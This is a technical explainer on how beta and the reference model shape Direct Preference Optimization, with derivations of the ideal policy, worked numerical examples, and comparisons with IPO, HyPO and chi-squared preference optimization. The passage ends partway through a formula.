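# Beta and the reference model in Direct Preference Optimization: how they trade drift against preference fit

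## What DPO computes from a pair of responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on choices between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses the way people would. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. DPO has the same goal but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on a dataset of pairs, using a loss that resembles ordinary binary classification. Developers adopted it quickly, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr, Llama 3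 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

DPO requires choosing a number, beta, and a reference model, against which the loss compares the model being trained. Practitioners expect both choices to control how far training moves the model from its starting point. Their effects depend on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

### The pair, the policy and the reference model

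A training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. OpenAI's customer guide, *Direct Preference Optimization*, gives an example in which the user asks how cold it is in San Francisco today. The preferred response describes morning clouds, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The rejected response is a single sentence saying that it isn't particularly cold. Either a person or a model can judge the responses, and according to Lambert, a strong language model rates them in most of the popular datasets.

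The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Language models write one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, with each token's probability conditional on the prompt and on everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

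$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response and π the policy. A log-probability of −110, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, is normal for a whole response. A 100-token response gets this value when the model gives each token a probability of roughly one third.

Every token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, largely regardless of quality. The *length-normalised* log-probability corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which can reverse the order of two responses. For example, a 100-token response with a sum of −110 scores higher than a 130-token response with a sum of −130, but after normalisation the longer response scores higher, at −1.00 against −1.10. Standard DPO uses the sum.

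The *reference model* is a frozen model whose probabilities serve as the baseline. It is usually a copy of the policy from just before DPO begins, which is the default in Hugging Face's widely used open-source DPO Trainer. In most cases, that policy has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference whenever they had one, because the responses in a preference dataset typically come from such a model. They had no suitable SFT model for their dialogue experiments, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the preferred responses.

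### From choices to a loss

To get from choices to numbers, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. As *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* and many other papers state it, every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that the preferred response y_w beats the rejected response y_l is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

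where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Only the difference in rewards counts. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the first response a 73% chance of winning, and so do rewards of 103 and 102. The assumption has a cost, since a single hidden score per response cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, do without it and study what repeated rounds of training do when preferences run in such circles.

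The other ingredient is a measure of distance from the reference model. For any one response, the *log-ratio* is the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) writes it out in full:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

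with ρ(x) the frequency of each prompt. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each of them 50%, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The log-ratios are 0.588 and −1.609, and the KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Individual log-ratios can be negative, but the average cannot, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The weighting by π also means that a response the policy would almost never write contributes almost nothing.

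RLHF combines the two ingredients in one objective: maximise the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence. This is where beta comes from. It is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues solved that objective for the best policy and then read the solution backwards, so that any policy implies a reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, this *implicit reward* is beta times the log-ratio:

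$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the leftover term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

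which training averages over the dataset and pushes down. Δ is the *margin*: the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, before any multiplication by beta.

This loss has no KL term. The usual reading, which *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats, is that DPO "implicitly incorporates the KL regularization" with strength beta. One of the main questions to settle with evidence is how far this implicit regularization actually limits drift from the reference model.

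### One pair by hand

Suppose that partway through training the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −110 and the rejected response −130. The reference model gives them −115 and −125. The log-ratios are then +5 and −5: the policy makes the preferred response about 148 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one about 148 times less likely. The margin is 5 − (−5) = 10. The loss depends on beta:

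| Beta | βΔ | Predicted chance that the preferred response wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.644 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin starts at zero and the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, whatever the beta. For this pair, the loss is still close to 0.693 at beta 0.01, while at beta 1 it is so low that the pair contributes almost no gradient.

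The policy is the same in all three rows, so a lower loss at a higher beta is not evidence of a better model. Reaching a loss of 0.313 takes a margin of 100 at beta 0.01, 10 at beta 0.1, and 1 at beta 1.

Length normalisation, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response, changes the scale again. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 130, the difference between the log-ratios falls from 10 to about 0.09. With a beta of 0.1, the loss is then 0.689, barely below its starting value. A beta that suits the summed loss is therefore far too small for the length-normalised loss, which Hugging Face offers as the "sigmoid_norm" option.

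The "rewards/margins" value in Hugging Face's training logs is the difference between implicit rewards, which is Δ multiplied by beta. It is also easy to mistake for Δ itself. For this pair, Δ is 10, but the logged value at beta 0.1 would be 1.

### Preference fit and drift

*Preference fit* is how well the implicit rewards predict which response people preferred. The simplest measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, and it depends on which score is used. Hugging Face logs accuracy by implicit reward, which counts a pair as correct whenever Δ is positive, at any beta. A pair can therefore count as correct even when the rejected response is more probable under the policy. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −140 and the rejected one −120, and the policy gives them −135 and −125. The margin is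 again 10 and the loss is the same as in the table, but the policy is still e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely to write the rejected response. If accuracy were measured by the policy's own probabilities, this pair would count as wrong.

*Drift* is how far the trained policy has moved from the reference model. It is usually measured by the KL divergence, which Rafailov and colleagues computed over whole responses to test prompts by summing the divergences at each token. A single preference pair is little evidence of drift, because the KL divergence averages over the responses the policy now writes, while the pair comes from a fixed dataset and may have been written by another model. A margin of 10 on one pair can occur with a small drift or a very large one.

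### Temperature, and other names for beta

In the code for their paper, Rafailov and colleagues describe beta as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". The term "temperature" comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, where the probability of a state is proportional to the exponential of a score divided by the temperature. High temperatures flatten the distribution, and at temperature zero it becomes a hard maximum. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses this zero-temperature convention for noiseless choices. The best policy under the RLHF objective has the same form, with the reward divided by beta, but a high beta brings the policy back toward the reference model.

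In the loss, though, beta multiplies the margin, so a larger beta makes the predicted preference sharper for a given margin, whereas a higher temperature would make it softer. This may be why descriptions of beta conflict. Hugging Face describes it in one place as the strength of the preference signal and in another as a control on deviation from the reference model, with higher values meaning less deviation. The documentation of EasyDeL, another training library, states that "Higher values make training focus more on preference matching", which contradicts nearly every other account.

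Beta also differs from the *sampling temperature*, which rescales token probabilities when a finished model generates text. Rafailov and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 in their summarisation tests after training, and that comparison did not involve beta.

Papers write the weight on the KL divergence differently, which can cause confusion. Chen and colleagues write it as 1/β and call β the inverse temperature, so in their paper a large beta means a weak pull towards the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced a relative of DPO called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. IPO's KL weight is usually τ (tau), and its loss pulls each margin towards a fixed target of 1/(2τ), as restated in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*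 (2023). Chen and colleagues write the same target as β/2, so a tau of 0.1 and a beta of 10 are the same setting, with a target margin of 5. In Hugging Face's trainer, the option named "beta" becomes tau when the user selects the IPO loss.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses alpha for the KL weight, and some authors use lambda. Lambda is easy to misread because in two of the losses that Liu and colleagues survey, it weights a supervised term and has nothing to do with KL divergence. A safe way to identify the KL weight is to find the KL term in a paper's objective and see what multiplies it. From here on, beta is that multiplier, and a large beta means a heavy penalty.

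After accounting for differences in notation, practitioners get nearly the same advice from each source. OpenAI lets customers set beta between 0 and 2 and describes high values as "more conservative" and low ones as "more aggressive". Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* also describes higher values as more conservative, and Microsoft says that a smaller beta lets the model drift further from the reference model. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* went further, stating, "We ignore the reference model as beta -> 0".

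The worked pair makes this advice plausible, since a smaller beta requires a larger margin for the same loss. But a larger margin on the training pairs doesn't necessarily mean a larger KL divergence, and real runs stop after a set number of steps, even if the margins would have kept growing. The example therefore doesn't show whether a smaller beta improves preference fit and increases drift, as people usually say.

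## Theory: the policy that each value of beta implies

The usual advice about beta comes from deriving the policy that scores best on the RLHF objective. For a given reward function, reference model and value of beta, there is exactly one such policy, referred to here as the *ideal policy*. Rafailov and colleagues constructed the DPO loss so that perfect training on perfect data would produce it. Real runs produce other policies, often very different ones, but the ideal policy shows what effect beta and the reference model would have if nothing else interfered.

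### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is to choose the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The solution takes three steps, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in an appendix. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation without changing which policy wins:

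$$\min_\pi \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

The reward can then move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the log of exp(r/β). The bracket becomes the log of π divided by π_ref × exp(r/β). That denominator isn't yet a probability distribution, since it doesn't sum to 1, so the last step is to divide it by its own total:

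$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x). The policy does not affect log Z(x), and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

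Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the least likely. At beta 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. The products are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to 2.793, and dividing by that total gives the third row of this table:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
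|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ideal, beta 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Ideal, beta 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Ideal, beta 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Ideal, beta 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At beta 1, a policy that always wrote the third response would get a reward of 2 and a divergence penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39, which is worse than the reference model's 0.70. The ideal policy gets a reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net score of 1.03. At beta 0.1, the penalty for the same divergence is a tenth as large, and always writing the third response scores 1.84, which is almost exactly the best possible score.

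The second response gains a little probability at beta 10 and loses a little at beta 1, although its reward is 1 in both cases. A response becomes more likely than under the reference model only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). This threshold is 0.73 at beta 10, just above the reference model's average reward, and 1.03 at beta 1. As beta falls, the threshold rises towards the highest reward available, and eventually every response except the best one loses probability.

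### The two limits of beta

When beta is very large, r/β is close to zero for every response, so every multiplier is close to 1 and the ideal policy is nearly the same as the reference model. As beta approaches zero, the multiplier for the best response becomes far larger than the others, and the ideal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward response that the reference model can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

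Between these limits, the ideal policy's KL divergence always rises as beta falls, unless all the responses have the same reward. (Its rate of change with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under the ideal policy, divided by β, which is never negative.) The standard advice that a smaller beta means more drift is therefore correct for ideal policies. The divergence cannot exceed minus the log of the reference model's probability for the best response, which in the example is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

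With a real language model the ceiling can be very high. The best response to a prompt might have a log-probability of −110 under the reference model, in which case the ideal policy can drift by up to 110 nats on that prompt. How far it does drift depends on an exchange rate. For any two responses a and b,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

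A reward advantage of 1 offsets a deficit in the reference model's log-probability of 1 nat at beta 1, 10 nats at beta 0.1, and 100 nats at beta 0.01. Language models give some positive probability to almost any string, so a small enough beta can promote a response that the reference model would never write in practice. This is dangerous when the reward comes from an imperfect model. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty partly on these grounds, saying that it keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately and prevents collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

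Some descriptions of beta reverse this relationship. In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a DPO variant that gives each preference pair its own beta. They write that larger values enforce stronger updates, while smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference model. The closed form rules this out for the ideal policy, but it can still be true of a short training run because beta also multiplies the gradient.

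### From the ideal policy to the DPO loss

So far the reward has been known and the policy unknown. DPO needs the reverse, since it has a policy and wants to know what reward that policy implies. Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is impractical to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

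Fortunately, this is the term that cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. In the three-response example at beta 1, the implicit rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. All three are lower than the true rewards by 1.027, which is log Z(x), and the gaps between them are still exactly 1. The formula then becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\beta \Delta^*)$$

where Δ\* is the ideal policy's margin. The true ideal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss.

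Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward in this way doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same ideal policy. In each family of reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

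This holds at any positive beta, so ideal policies at different betas all fit the preferences equally well, as measured by their implicit rewards. A policy at beta 0.01 has margins 100 times larger than one at beta 1, but after multiplying by beta, both give the same predicted preferences. In the ideal case, beta therefore trades drift against expected reward and does not change the accuracy of the implicit rewards. Any effect of beta on that accuracy in a real run must come from something the derivation leaves out, such as limited data or incomplete training.

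The derivation also fixes the units of beta. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes a particular amount of noise in people's choices for a given gap in reward. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) makes this noise explicit by dividing the reward gap by a scale s before applying the logistic function. DPO's beta then equals the KL weight divided by s, and the usual derivation sets s to 1. If a reward model's scores are ten times as spread out, so that s is 10, RLHF on those scores with a KL weight of 1 has the same ideal policy as DPO with a beta of 0.1. Comparing a DPO beta with an RLHF KL weight therefore requires accounting for the scale of the rewards, and preference data alone cannot separate the KL weight from s.

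### How large a margin each preference asks for

If a fraction p of annotators prefer one response to the other, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted preference σ(βΔ) equals p. Solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved an equivalent formula for both DPO and RLHF, under the assumption that the data contain the true proportions. The ideal margins, in nats, are:

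| Share who prefer the response | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 220 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |

These margins are on a log scale, so the probability ratios differ much more between columns than the margins do. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probabilities and 75% of annotators prefer the first. At beta 1, the ideal policy is three times as likely to write the first response as the second, which matches the annotators' 3-to-1 split. At beta 0.1 it is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely, and at beta 0.01 the ratio is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At both of these lower values, the policy almost never writes the second response, even though 25% of annotators prefer it.

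A margin of 110 nats is less extreme when spread over many tokens. If both responses have 100 tokens and each contributes half the margin, the average token in the preferred response becomes about 1.7 times as likely, and the average token in the rejected response becomes less likely by the same factor. This is still a large change for a pair on which a quarter of the annotators disagreed.

Unanimous preferences have no finite ideal margin, because log(p/(1−p)) grows without limit as p approaches 1, whatever the value of beta. Chen, Malladi and colleagues distinguish a preference that everyone shares from a pair that only one person has judged. The ideal margin is infinite in the first case, but in the second, p can't be estimated well without more judgments. Most preference datasets record only one judgment or the majority's choice, and the DPO loss treats the two cases alike.

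### The reference model as a fixed offset

The definition of the margin compares the policy with the reference model on each response separately. Rearranging the terms gives the form that Kruzhilov uses:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{policy's gap}} \; - \; \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{reference model's gap}}$$

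Because the reference model is frozen, the gap between its log-probabilities for the two responses in a pair is constant, and training software can compute it once in advance. In the earlier example, the reference model's log-probabilities were −115 and −125, a gap of 10. Any other values with the same gap, such as −15 and −25, would have produced the same loss for the same policy. The loss contains no other information about the reference model, including the probabilities it gives to responses outside the dataset.

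The offset determines how much work it takes to change a ranking. At the ideal margin,

$$\text{ideal policy's gap} = \text{reference model's gap} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the ideal policy is more likely to write the preferred response only if this sum is positive. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer a response, but the reference model's log-probability for it is 20 nats lower than for the rejected one. At beta 0.1, the ideal margin of 11 raises the gap from −20 to −9, and the ideal policy is still about 8,000 times more likely to write the rejected response. At beta 0.05, the margin is 22, the gap is +2, and the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly. The switch happens at a beta of log 3 / 20, or about 0.055. If 90% of annotators preferred the response, a beta just under 0.11 would be enough.

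The same condition sets a threshold on the loss. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that if the reference model's gap is −c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only if the loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). For a gap of −20, this threshold is 0.127 at beta 0.1 and 0.313 at beta 0.05. At the ideal margin for a 75% preference, the loss on the majority's choice is −log 0.75, or 0.288, at every beta. This is below the threshold at beta 0.05 but above it at beta 0.1.

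To see how often this matters, Chen, Malladi and colleagues applied the formula to pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. They calculated the ideal policy's ranking accuracy, meaning how often it gives the preferred response the higher probability, over a range of betas. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, this was 90% at the least favourable beta and 100% at the most favourable. For Google's Gemma-7B-IT, it ranged from 67% to 100%. The released models scored only 42% and 40%, far below the lower figures, so the reference offset at the ideal margin explains only part of their errors. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that trained policies' own ranking accuracy exceeded 50% only when beta was small enough, which is the direction the theory predicts.

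Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the same condition from the reward gap and draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that the ideal policy ranks every pair correctly, and that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when it doesn't. The first claim looks mistaken. The derivation requires the ideal policy to favour the preferred response more than the reference model does, but it doesn't require a positive gap. A gap of −9 is enough when the reference model's gap is −20. The second claim conflicts with the proof by Chen, Malladi and colleagues that DPO and RLHF share an ideal policy, even when that policy ranks some pairs incorrectly. Yang and colleagues themselves accept that RLHF's best policy prefers the rejected response in these cases.

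They have a stronger case that the loss can fall without correcting the ranking. Any policy whose gap on this pair is between −20 and 0 has a lower loss than the reference model but still ranks the pair wrongly.

### What the derivation assumes

All of these results assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), the ideal margins for the separate pairs contradict one another.

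They also depend on coverage. The reference model must give every response a positive probability, because multiplying zero by exp(r/β) still gives zero. The comparisons must also link the responses together, which Yang and colleagues state as a requirement that the compared pairs for each prompt form a connected graph. In the three-response example, comparing the first response with the second and the second with the third is enough, because the two margins add up to the margin between the first and the third. If no comparison involves the third response, the DPO loss does not determine its probability, even though the RLHF objective has a single best value for it.

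The policy must also be able to represent the ideal. Rafailov and colleagues derive the closed form for an unrestricted policy, which can set the probability of each response independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so raising one probability usually changes others. Yang and colleagues instead allow a bounded error between the ideal gap and the best gap the network can reach. They also allow for errors in the estimated preferences, which shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N independent samples, and for training that stops before reaching the minimum.

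Estimation error matters more when beta is small, because the ideal margin is the log-odds divided by beta. If the true share is 75% but the share in the sample is 80%, the ideal margin is too large by about 0.29 nats at beta 1 and 29 nats at beta 0.01.

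## Theory: where the reference model stops restraining the policy

The DPO loss depends only on the margins of the pairs in the dataset, so a policy can reach a low loss while drifting much further from the reference model than the ideal policy would.

### Preferences with only one label

A unanimous preference has no finite ideal margin at any beta, and a pair with only one judgment always looks unanimous. On such pairs, beta affects how fast the margin grows in training but doesn't limit how large it can get.

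Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out in October 2023 that when every judgment on a pair favours the same response, the ideal policy never writes the rejected one, whatever the KL weight. This is common when each pair has only a few judgments. Their example is a pair where 80% of people would prefer the same response. Three judgments on that pair have a 51% chance of all favouring it.

RLHF seems less prone to this in practice, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to its separate reward model. Developers regularise that model so that it underfits the preference data, which keeps its reward gaps finite and lets the KL penalty balance them. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early can have a similar effect.

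Their repair starts from a more general objective. It replaces the reward with a function Ψ of the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, and they put a high value on near-certainty: raising a win probability from 98% to 99% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO sets Ψ(q) = q instead, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss for one pair is

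$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

and, unlike DPO's, it rises again once the margin passes the target. When a share p of the judgments favour a response, the average IPO loss on the pair is lowest at a margin of (2p − 1)/(2β). At beta 0.1, the best margins in nats are:

| Share who prefer the response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
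| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite value | 5.0 |

The same beta can regularise the policy by different amounts in the two columns, because IPO weighs the KL divergence against a probability and DPO weighs it against a Bradley–Terry reward. Only the last row shows a difference that retuning beta could not remove.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this repair does not require the squared loss. It rewrites IPO as a classifier with soft labels, whose target for the predicted win probability is σ(1/2), or about 62%, compared with 100% for DPO. Conservative DPO, which uses DPO's own loss with soft labels, also has a finite target, which is 22 nats at beta 0.1 with labels of 90% and 10%.

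A policy can meet a finite target and still rank a pair of responses wrongly if the reference model ranks them wrongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that IPO's target for the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is the reference model's gap plus 1/(2β). If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 20 nats higher than for the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss at beta 0.1 still has it 15 nats higher. Correcting the ranking requires a beta below 0.025.

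*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* raises a more basic objection. Multiplying the policy's probabilities for both responses by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged, so the DPO and IPO losses don't change either. Each loss can keep the ratio between the two probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but it can't keep the probabilities themselves near the reference model's. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique solution, but their proof assumes that the data can contain every response the reference model could write. A dataset with one pair per prompt is far from meeting that assumption.

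### Responses outside the dataset

For example, the reference model might give three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the dataset compares only the first two.

| | First response | Second response | Third response | Margin, first over second | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
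| Policy B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.23 |

Policy B's probabilities for the first two responses are a tenth of policy A's, and the difference has moved to the third response, which nobody has judged. The two policies have the same DPO loss at every beta, although policy B has drifted about 12 times as far from the reference model. IPO has the same problem. At a beta of 0.455, both policies meet its target margin of 1.10, so both have a loss of zero.

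*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states the general condition in terms of *coverage*, which describes how well the data represent the responses a policy might write. The paper assumes that the pairs are sampled from the reference model, so a response that the reference model rarely writes is also rare in the data. *Global coverage* requires that no possible policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. If this holds and DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's samples, the trained policy falls short of the best RLHF score by an amount at most proportional to C√ε.

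In the three-response example, C is 5. For a language model, C is so large that the guarantee is useless in practice. A policy that always writes the same response, with a reference log-probability of −110, already requires a C of about 10⁴⁸.

Song and colleagues prove that, without global coverage, a DPO policy can fit the data closely and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Their construction also has three responses, but the reference model gives the third zero probability. The implicit rewards of the first two are both too low by √ε, so each has only exp(−√ε/β) times its ideal probability, and the third gets the rest. The same error moves more probability to the third response when beta is smaller. If √ε is 0.1, the third gets about 10% at beta 1 and 63% at beta 0.1.

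The proof shows that such a policy exists, but Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce it. Neural language models also give every response a positive probability, so in practice the divergence would be large, not infinite.

RLHF avoids the problem by sampling from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to the policy's current outputs. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss, estimated from fresh policy samples that need no preference labels.

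They tested it on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, with two sizes of the Pythia language model, one pass over the data and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model drifted by at least 1.3 nats per token on average. This is good evidence that DPO's built-in restraint was weak in this setting, and that an explicit KL term can reduce drift without hurting quality. However, adding that term requires generating text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

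Other repairs avoid sampling. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* proposes replacing the KL penalty with a supervised term that keeps the policy's probability high on the data that trained the reference model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove that a similar method, DPO with a supervised term, lacks the guarantee they seek unless the set of available policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies is also available. Language models do not meet that condition.

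Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the log of the probability ratio z = π/π_ref, χPO uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

This corresponds to adding a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, to the RLHF objective. It grows with the ratio itself, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily than the KL penalty does. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to roughly exp(R/β). With the extra penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit drops from about 22,000 to about 11, ignoring constant factors.

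The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with a suitable beta, the shortfall in expected reward is at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

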